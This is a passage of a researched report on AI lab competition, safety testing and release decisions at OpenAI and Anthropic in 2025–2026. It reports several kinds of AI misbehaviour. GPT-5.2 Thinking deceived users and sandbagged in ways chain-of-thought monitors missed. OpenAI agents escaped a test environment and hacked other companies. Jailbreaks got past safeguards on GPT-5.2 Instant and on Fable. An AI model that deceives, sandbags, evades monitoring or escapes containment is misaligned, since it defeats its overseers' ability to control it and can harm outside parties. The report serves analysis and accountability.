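Accounts differ on whether the code red changed the release date. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* cited The Verge's sources as saying that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2 from later in December to the 9th. TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* noted that some employees reportedly asked for a later date to improve the model, but did not say that they wanted more time for safety tests.

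Fidji Simo told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", and that OpenAI had been building the model for many months. Kahn (2025) concluded in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that OpenAI had completed the model before Altman's memo, because outside customers had been trying it for several weeks. Simo and The Verge's sources may both be partly right, because a company can bring forward the launch of a model that is nearly ready.

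Unlike the earlier episodes, this one has documentary evidence: Altman's memo shows that Google's release led OpenAI to change its priorities within two weeks. But the reported passages don't mention testing, so the claim that competition from Google reduced testing of GPT-5.2 depends on unnamed sources and the launch date. The code red may have hurried GPT-5.2, but it also delayed other products, including AI agents, which act on a user's behalf and carry their own risks. That gave OpenAI more time to work on them.

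Altman said that Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT's metrics less than expected and that OpenAI would leave the code red by January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still missed OpenAI's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It seems to have passed a billion by November 2026, when its count of paying customers implied nearly 1.2 billion weekly users.

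OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026, after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses. GPT-5.2 may have helped OpenAI compete with Google, but Anthropic still won the customers who mattered most for revenue.

### GPT-5.2's safety results

OpenAI had released GPT-5.2's predecessor, GPT-5.1, 29 days earlier. The company could work this fast partly because it prepared several models at once and reused its safeguards. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the safeguards for GPT-5.1 as largely the same as those for GPT-5, and OpenAI said much the same about GPT-5.2.

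In OpenAI's own tests, the new model was mostly as safe as GPT-5.1 or safer. It responded better than GPT-5.1 in conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. The slower version, GPT-5.2 Thinking, deceived users significantly less often than GPT-5.1, in 1.6% of the real conversations OpenAI sampled before the release. For example, it invented facts or claimed to have used a tool when it had not. The new model also nearly always resisted malicious instructions hidden in emails or other outside data, but OpenAI had taken those tests from the same data it used for training, so they don't show how the model would handle new attacks.

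Jailbreaks succeeded more often against GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version, than against GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI traced some of the errors to faulty grading, but the rest appeared to be a real decline in how the model handled some requests for illicit help, which the company said it would investigate for future updates. OpenAI therefore released the model knowing of a decline it had not yet explained, which a lab under less time pressure might not have done. But the decline was modest, and the model still did better on this test than the October version of GPT-5 Instant. An outside review, *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, found no major safety concerns.

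OpenAI seems to have answered one of the criticisms from April 2025 by basing its conclusions about GPT-5.2's cyber abilities and capacity to improve AI on final checkpoints. It had changed less on fine-tuning. The company said its methods for drawing out dangerous abilities included special prompts and supporting software, and acknowledged that fine-tuning could reveal more.

On 24 April 2026, more than four months after launching GPT-5.2, OpenAI added new test results to the model's system card. It had tested whether another model could detect misbehaviour by reading GPT-5.2 Thinking's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI found this somewhat harder than with GPT-5 Thinking.

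One of the largest declines was in tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. OpenAI's staff reviewed the cases the monitor had missed and judged them to be genuine. In one example, the model wrote that it should not use a hint it had been given, but the hint still made it more likely to choose a wrong answer. Another large decline, in tests involving the model's memory, may have come partly from flaws in the tests.

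Millions of people were already using GPT-5.2 when OpenAI disclosed this weakness. OpenAI found it with a test suite that researchers published only in 2025, so the delay doesn't prove that the company rushed the launch. If the suite was not ready before the launch, a few more weeks with the older tests would not have revealed the problem.

### Testing in 2026

There seems to be no public figure for how long OpenAI tested its 2026 models that compares directly with the six months for GPT-4. The company's documents from that year describe what it tested in more detail than how long the testing took. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on prompts typical of real use, mainly to catch regressions, where a new model does worse than an older one. It said it would investigate further if it saw a more substantial decline in the most important safety categories.

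Such checks suit a company that releases models often because it can repeat them quickly, but they may miss a slow decline. If a lab accepted a drop of half a percentage point in each of six releases, the last model would be three points worse than the model released before the first drop, even though no single check had shown a large drop. Comparing each model with several older ones reduces this risk, and OpenAI did so in some of its tests of GPT-5.2.

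The time between finishing a model and releasing it is also a weaker indicator of safety than it once was, because a capable enough model can do damage during training and testing. In August 2026, OpenAI cited this risk as a reason for pausing some training for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

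## Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In 2022 Anthropic had a chatbot it could have released before ChatGPT, but it chose to wait. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company feared releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Anthropic decided that the race had started anyway. It launched Claude in March 2023, as NDTV reported, about three and a half months after ChatGPT.

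Anthropic had expressed this worry years before Amodei spoke. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published the month Claude came out, said that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and that the company wasn't confident things would go well.

TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile, said the delay in releasing Claude had probably cost the company billions of dollars. Nobody can check that figure, because it depends on how Claude would have sold in a market that didn't yet exist. Amodei said the delay lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Anthropic hasn't regained that lead and still earns most of its money from businesses, but its revenue run rate overtook OpenAI's in 2026. The delay also had a commercial benefit. TIME reported that many people in AI safety took it as a sign that Amodei put safety before money, and a reputation for safety later helped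 Anthropic hire researchers from OpenAI.

Amodei thought the world had "probably" gained a few months. The gain would have been smaller if people at OpenAI already knew how good Claude was.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and act alone. Each level came with safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft of the model. If Anthropic became able to build more capable models before it had the safeguards for them, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

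To know when to stop, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The company wanted the tests to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous. A model just below that threshold could pass one test and grow at most fourfold before the next, so Anthropic would catch it at no more than two-thirds of the dangerous level.

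Two other parts of the policy dealt with commercial pressure. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. It also refused to use other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, saying that this would lead to a "race to the bottom". It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but this would hardly have covered a commercial rival with weaker safeguards. Even in such an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments first.

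Anthropic loosened some of these rules well before 2026. In October 2024, it admitted that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work, and dropped the sixfold buffer because its methods couldn't measure one reliably. These technical reasons are plausible, though fewer tests also suit a company that wants to release models quickly.

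The more important change was a footnote, in place by March 2025, in which Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. In the main text, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model needed stronger security than it had in place.

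### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to implement regardless of other companies, including keeping its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. A separate, more demanding list sets out the safeguards Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

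The company replaced its general promise to pause with a commitment to publish more about its safety work. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that it calls "not hard commitments", and grade its own progress toward them. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

A promise to delay survives in an appendix about competitors, but only for models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". These are models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, which in version 3.0 meant being able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. For such a model, Anthropic will delay development and release in two situations:

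- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety case. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

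Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead in months or in points on any index, and it decides for itself whether it has one. The promise applies only if the evidence of a lead is clear, so Anthropic can go ahead when the evidence is uncertain. Clear evidence will be rare at the frontier. Leads there typically last only weeks, so one might disappear before Anthropic finished the safety work it was waiting for.

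The second condition is also hard to meet, since it fails if even one competitor is careless. If five rivals were close to such a model and each independently had an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all five were careful would be only 33%.

| Version | When Anthropic promises to stop | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
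| 2.1, March 2025 | Whenever a model needs stronger security than it has | It may lower the required safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | For highly capable models, if it has a significant lead or all close rivals are careful | No promise to stop, unless it has a significant lead |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, but it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in 3.0 |

After readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause when the appendix didn't require it, the company clarified in April 2026 that it could. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also required its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, to approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead rested largely on the dangers that other companies' models already posed.

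The July version also reduced the number of employees who can check the company's reasoning. Anthropic had promised to show the full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now has to show them to at least 200 people, which was less than 4% of its workforce that September. Everyone else with clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

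### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if one lab pauses while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the lab that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. The argument has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by continuing, whatever the others do. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, similarly said in a 2026 petition that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

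In a post explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) said it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, so that it could persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models had reached a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. They passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, yet passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave unclear results too, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

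Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest security standard for models, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written weak requirements for the higher levels and then met them, but it said this would go against the spirit of the policy.

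Whether pausing alone would do more harm than good depends partly on how long the pause lasts. Software teams switch quickly to a better model, but OpenAI regained much of its lost business within about five months in 2026. A lab that paused for a few weeks while still selling its existing models would probably not fall behind permanently. A lab that paused until it reached a level of security nobody knows how to achieve might never catch up. Anthropic's argument is strong against an open-ended pause, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't keep a promise to stop for three months, for example. RAND's highest security standard is also an extreme example, since Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry mostly ask for the level below it.

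The argument also works better for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help making a weapon can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so one careful lab's pause may barely reduce that risk. But each lab adds its own risk of an accident with its models. If three labs each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that way, the total risk is about 6%. If one of them stops, the risk falls to about 4%, unless the other two speed up in response. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. If OpenAI had paused that work beforehand, the attack would not have happened, whatever its competitors were doing.

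Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals pressed ahead, had "not yet arisen". As far as is publicly known, the old pledge had never forced it to pause. When its models came close to level 3, it introduced the stricter safeguards in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. It gave up the pledge because it expected that keeping it would later become too costly.

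### What a conditional promise is worth

Critics argue that a promise that lapses under competition doesn't constrain a lab, because competition tempts the lab to break it. A lab with a long lead can easily wait, so it hardly needs a rule telling it to. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, described the original pledge as a promise that Anthropic would stop building its tools if it believed they were becoming more capable than it could control. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to stop only if its rivals are far behind or equally careful.

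Anthropic's account of the old policy partly supports the critics. The company said that having to meet the level 3 standard had pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. The requirement worked, by its account, but it has now replaced such firm requirements at the higher levels with goals it can miss. In version 3.0 it wrote that safety work could conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", which is a good reason to want a rule that managers can't easily set aside.

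Anthropic met some of the new goals quickly. By April 2026 it had finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It had also launched a set of ambitious security research projects, though launching them is much easier than achieving the security they are meant to deliver.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied to the critics in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He is right that the pledge was never legally binding, since the board could change it after consulting the trust. The 2025 footnote also supports him, but the 2023 version doesn't contain so broad a warning. Its exception was for something like a rogue state on the verge of causing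 a catastrophe, and it rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models could excuse Anthropic's.

If the board could always change the policy, the old promise to pause worked mainly by making it embarrassing to continue. Employees could point to the promise, and some had joined because of it. Anthropic can now continue in the same circumstances without breaking its word, so staff and outsiders have weaker grounds to object. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, considers an honest policy better than commitments the company won't keep, but warns that other labs may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

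The rewritten policy is still the clearest document linking competition to a weaker safety rule at any frontier lab. Anthropic says it changed the policy because of what other developers might do. But it was not behind when it made the change in February 2026. It led in coding, and its revenue was growing faster than OpenAI's. There is also no evidence that the new version led it to shorten a test or bring forward a release. That summer, the company paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, although it had dropped its pledge to pause.

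Pausing had also become much more expensive since 2023, when Anthropic was a small company that promised to plan its finances around a possible pause. By November 2026 it had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity, and it must pay much of that whether or not it has a new model to sell. The governance commitments in version 3.0 include no promise to keep a pause affordable. Anthropic doesn't give money as a reason for the rewrite, but committing its future revenue to data centres has left it less free to act on its worries.

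### How OpenAI and Google treat careless rivals

Other labs had made their promises conditional before Anthropic rewrote its own. Of the 12 companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were in both groups. OpenAI promised not to release a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reached "Critical", OpenAI promised to have safeguards during development too.

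The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR used in its comparison, allows OpenAI to relax safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind is vaguer in its Frontier Safety Framework. It says that whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones, but it doesn't set comparable limits on how far it could relax them.

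OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the three on paper, because its safeguards apply by default and it can make an exception only if a careless rival gives it grounds. Under Anthropic's version 3.0, the company can go ahead with the most capable models by default, and must delay only if it finds evidence that it has a lead or that its rivals are being careful. The difference may be smaller in practice, because OpenAI also decides for itself whether its conditions are met, and a lab can satisfy the rule about staying more protective than a competitor by being only slightly better than a very careless one.

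### Claude Mythos Preview

Six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had a model it considered too dangerous to release widely. Axios reported that on 7 April 2026 the company revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, including some flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries.

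The new policy did not require Anthropic to hold Mythos back. Its promise to delay covers only models that can greatly accelerate AI research, and its table of dangerous capabilities has no entry for cyberattacks, although METR had listed cyber operations among the threats that the previous version covered. Anthropic's voluntary decision supports its claim that it can be careful without a binding promise, but the written rules didn't cover the first serious danger to appear after the rewrite.

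Anthropic was evidently doing well enough to hold Mythos back from general release. Its revenue was growing fast that spring, and it had just passed OpenAI in Ramp's index of business customers. The restriction probably lost it some business, though. By May many developers were going back to OpenAI, and a general release of Mythos might have kept some of them. But Anthropic was so short of computing power that it might have struggled to serve a popular new model, in which case the restriction would have lost it less business than it seems.

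Anthropic could hold back a model in 2026 without serious commercial harm partly because it already had other models that businesses were eager to buy. A technical lead alone doesn't explain it, because in 2022 Anthropic also held back a model that no rival had matched in public, and it lost the consumer market.

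## Releases delayed by the US government in June and July 2026

Anthropic chose to hold back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June the US government delayed models that Anthropic, and then OpenAI, had finished and wanted to sell, keeping them from most customers for two to three weeks. These cases are therefore a rare chance to see what a lab loses from a delay caused by neither its own caution nor a weak model.

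### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept selling its older ones.

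The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis uncertain. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreign nationals. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. But someone who sends Fable a prompt receives an answer, not the model's trained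 parameters, and regulators had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a rival can use a model's answers to train a copy.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) described the order as the first use of export controls on access to an AI model. He thought the legal theory was plausible for the parameters and perhaps for dangerous outputs, but doubted that it covered all remote use. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

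On 26 June the US Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 trusted organisations, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported that the exemption covered foreign employees of both Anthropic and those organisations. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after about 18 days offline.

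### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was not subject to an export order. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government review 30 days before release. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was releasing the model first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

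About 20 partners got access to the preview, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*, which cites Bloomberg. The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* reported that OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, but that the criteria were unclear. The preview covered the whole GPT-5.6 family, so most customers also couldn't use Terra and Luna, the cheaper models meant for everyday work.

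The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, then ran additional tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and the administration allowed a public launch on 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. If OpenAI would otherwise have released the models to everyone on 26 June, the delay was 13 days.

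### The payback window

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the Trump White House on AI, argued that such delays could do serious damage. Willison (2026) quoted the argument on the day OpenAI announced its preview. Ball wrote that a lab recovers a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay leaves the lab less time to make its money back. He added that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world, not to 100 approved customers.

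A hypothetical model that earns $100 million a week above its running costs for 26 weeks, until a rival releases something as good, would earn $2.6 billion. An 18-day delay would cut that by about $257 million, or a tenth, if the rival's release date stayed the same. If the rival's release also slipped by 18 days, the lab would earn the same amount later. If the rival was 13 days late, as GPT-5.6 apparently was, the lab would lose five days of earnings, or less than 3% of the 26 weeks.

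The loss is larger if customers take up a model gradually. If weekly earnings start at zero and rise steadily until the rival arrives, an 18-day delay costs about 19% of the total, because the model loses the highest-earning weeks at the end of its window. Sales of the lab's older models during the delay reduce the loss. If those models bring in $60 million for every $100 million the new one would have earned, the original 10% loss falls to 4%.

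Prices fell quickly in 2026, which supports Ball's premise. The effective price businesses paid per million tokens dropped 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Part of this drop probably came from businesses choosing cheaper models, so the margin on any one model may not have fallen by as much.

On 24 July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which it said came close to Fable at half the price, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026). Fable had launched only 45 days earlier and had been offline for 18 of those days, so the suspension took up 40% of the time before Anthropic released a comparable model. But customers who moved to Opus 5 were still paying Anthropic, so the company lost much less than this figure suggests.

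### The effect on revenue

Hammond (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the government's limit on Fable, but had recovered by August. Its run rate rose 38%, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, or about 18% a month. Growth had been faster in the spring. Fable was on sale throughout July, so the suspension can hardly explain why growth was still slower that month, or why July's run rate fell short of the $80 billion that the most optimistic investors had expected.

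Fable's share of American businesses' spending on Anthropic levelled off at about 11% after its return. If it would have had the same share of all Anthropic's revenue from the start, 18 days without it would have cost roughly $255 million in lost sales at May's run rate. That is 6.5% of a month's revenue, enough to make June look weak, but less than 2% of what Anthropic earned in the first half of the year. The real loss would have been smaller if customers spent some of that money on older Claude models, and larger if a smoother launch would have made Fable more popular.

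Older models accounted for most of Anthropic's business. In July, 28% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic went to Claude Opus 4.8 and only 8% to Fable, according to figures that Willison (2026) reproduced in a blog note. Customers had also had just three days to build on Fable before it became unavailable. An order from Commerce to withdraw Opus 4.8 would have broken systems that companies relied on every day.

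The suspension does not seem to be the main reason for Fable's weak sales after its return. Analysts and investors told Hammond that the main reasons were its high price and that older models could do most of the work businesses needed. Fable cost $10 per million input tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Kharazian, at Ramp, also blamed data retention rules, which the Trump administration imposed, according to Hammond's article. But in its 12 June statement, Anthropic had presented a 30-day retention requirement as its own safety measure, one that carried "real costs for us with customers". If Kharazian meant that requirement, Anthropic's safety measure may have lost it sales for longer than the suspension did.

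NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) called the shutdown "commercially costly" but gave no figure. OpenAI's loss is even harder to estimate. Its annualised revenue rose 35% between the start of July and late August, and Hammond's sources credited the launch of GPT-5.6. The delay did not prevent that growth, though a launch on 26 June might have brought some of it forward by two weeks.

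### Whether customers left and came back

There don't appear to be public counts of cancelled contracts or of sign-ups with rivals during the suspension, so payment data are the nearest substitute. Anthropic did not lose business customers overall. In July, 43.5% of businesses in Ramp's index paid Anthropic, up 1.1 percentage points from June, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. That puts June's share at about 42.4%, eight points higher than April's. The share could have risen sharply in May and fallen slightly in June, but these figures rule out a lasting mass departure.

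Some spending does seem to have moved. The payments firm Slash compared card payments in June and July and found that Anthropic "retook the lead from OpenAI" in July (*How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, 2026), so OpenAI was ahead in June. The timing fits customers leaving Anthropic during the suspension and returning afterwards. But the evidence is weak, because Slash's customers may differ from other businesses, and Anthropic was already struggling with outages and competition from GPT-5.5 before the government stepped in.

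The two labs together received about 97.5% of AI spending on Slash's cards in June and 97.8% in July. Critics mentioned by NDTV Profit said the shutdown gave valuable time to Chinese developers of open models. If they expected customers to switch at once, these figures count against them. Kharazian, in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, likewise saw no visible loss of customers at OpenAI or Anthropic from the demand for cheaper models. But the critics may still be right about the technology. Nobody had delayed the developers of open models, and their models were about four months behind the closed frontier that spring, a gap small enough for three more weeks of work to matter.

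Sales figures show that businesses took up Fable more slowly than Anthropic's earlier top models, which gives little support to the idea that a government ban could have worked as advertising. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post from the time, had suggested that people would value a model more if officials thought it too powerful to release.

### Why a longer lag would cost more

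Customers had good reasons to wait in June. They knew that Anthropic had a better model and that the government was keeping it from them. Three days into the suspension, Rozenshtein wrote that both sides had signalled they wanted a quick settlement. Few companies would switch providers over a gap they expected to close within weeks. Customers have no such assurance when a lab is behind because its training has gone badly.

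Developers also had no much better model to switch to. OpenAI's best generally available model was still GPT-5.5, and Fable had been back for eight days when GPT-5.6 reached the public. If the government had stopped only Anthropic, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, more developers might have tried it and kept using it.

Anthropic's shortage of computing power probably limited the loss too, because the company could use the freed chips to run its other models. If it had had spare capacity, it would have kept paying for those chips while they sat idle. The shortage may also have limited the loss when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic's shortage had seemed the worst of any AI company's, according to Fortune (2026), and the company had tested removing Claude Code from the $20 subscription for some new users.

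For these reasons, the small loss in June is a poor guide to what a six-month lag would cost. Six months is about ten times as long as 18 days, so scaling up the $255 million loss gives about $2.6 billion, but the real figure could be many times higher. Customers who put up with an older model for a few weeks might leave if they couldn't tell when the wait would end, and the lab would then lose their spending on its other models too.

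### What the labs did to get back on sale

The government accused Anthropic of putting its product ahead of safety, as people fear labs will do in a race. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and that it refused. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

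Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it said every model it had tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, keeping Fable on sale added very little danger. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, though it said CAISI's researchers had found Fable's safeguards extremely strong. The episode shows that Anthropic wanted to keep selling the model, but not that it knowingly accepted a serious risk to do so.

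Anthropic then worked with the government to train a new classifier for Fable that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which annoys the customers who bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test them before broad release.

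In these cases, the labs' wish to sell their models sooner led to more safety work. Anthropic needed the government's approval, and the quickest way to get it was to fix what worried officials. OpenAI had a similar reason to send its experts to Washington. When the government isn't involved, a lab that wants to save three weeks can test less.

However, this kind of pressure improves only what a regulator checks. In June the government was deciding who could use GPT-5.6, not how OpenAI ran its models internally. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

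## The valuations and public offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, delays of two to three weeks cost Anthropic and OpenAI little in sales. Falling behind could affect their valuations more, because investors pay for profits that may be years away, and a small change in investors' expectations can move a valuation by more than a year's revenue. Both labs also sell shares to pay for computing capacity, so a lower valuation would leave them with less money to catch up.

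### Valuations since 2025

When a private company raises money, its valuation is the price of a share in that funding round multiplied by the total number of shares. In late May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, passing OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The previous December it had been in talks at a valuation of more than $300 billion and aimed for about $26 billion in revenue in 2026, according to Patria.cz's *Anthropic plánuje v příštím roce IPO*. It passed that revenue target within the first nine months of the year, taking in $33.2 billion, as Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

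On 29 September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March (Reuters, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*).

The table divides each valuation by the run rate nearest in date. The figures for the 2025 funding rounds and Anthropic's February 2026 round come from the companies' announcements, and the price of OpenAI's employee share sale comes from press reports. OpenAI's ratios before September 2026 are rough because they use year-end run rates.

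| Date | Company | Event | Valuation ($bn) | Run rate ($bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Funding round | 61.5 | 2 | 31 |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Funding round | 300 | 5.5 | 55 |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Funding round | 183 | 5 | 37 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Employee share sale | 500 | 20 | 25 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | Talks | over 300 | 9 | 33 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Funding round | 380 | 14 | 27 |
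| March 2026 | OpenAI | Funding round | 852 | 20 | 43 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Funding round | 965 | 47 | 21 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Talks | 1,400 | 50 | 28 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Public offering | 1,500 | 81 | 19 |

Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold between September 2025 and November 2026, entirely because its revenue grew. Investors paid about half as much for each dollar of revenue at the end as at the start. The ratio of valuation to revenue goes out of date quickly. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would be 42.6 times Anthropic's May revenue run rate. The same valuation would have been 25 times its run rate at the end of October.

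OpenAI lost its lead in revenue in the spring, but the valuation it was seeking in September was 64% higher than in March. Investors were also considering paying more per dollar of OpenAI's revenue than Anthropic's investors paid in November. The comparison is imperfect, partly because OpenAI's figure comes from talks, not a completed sale. Still, falling behind Anthropic seems to have made OpenAI the less valuable of the two companies without reducing what investors would pay for it.

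### What a six-month slip would cost

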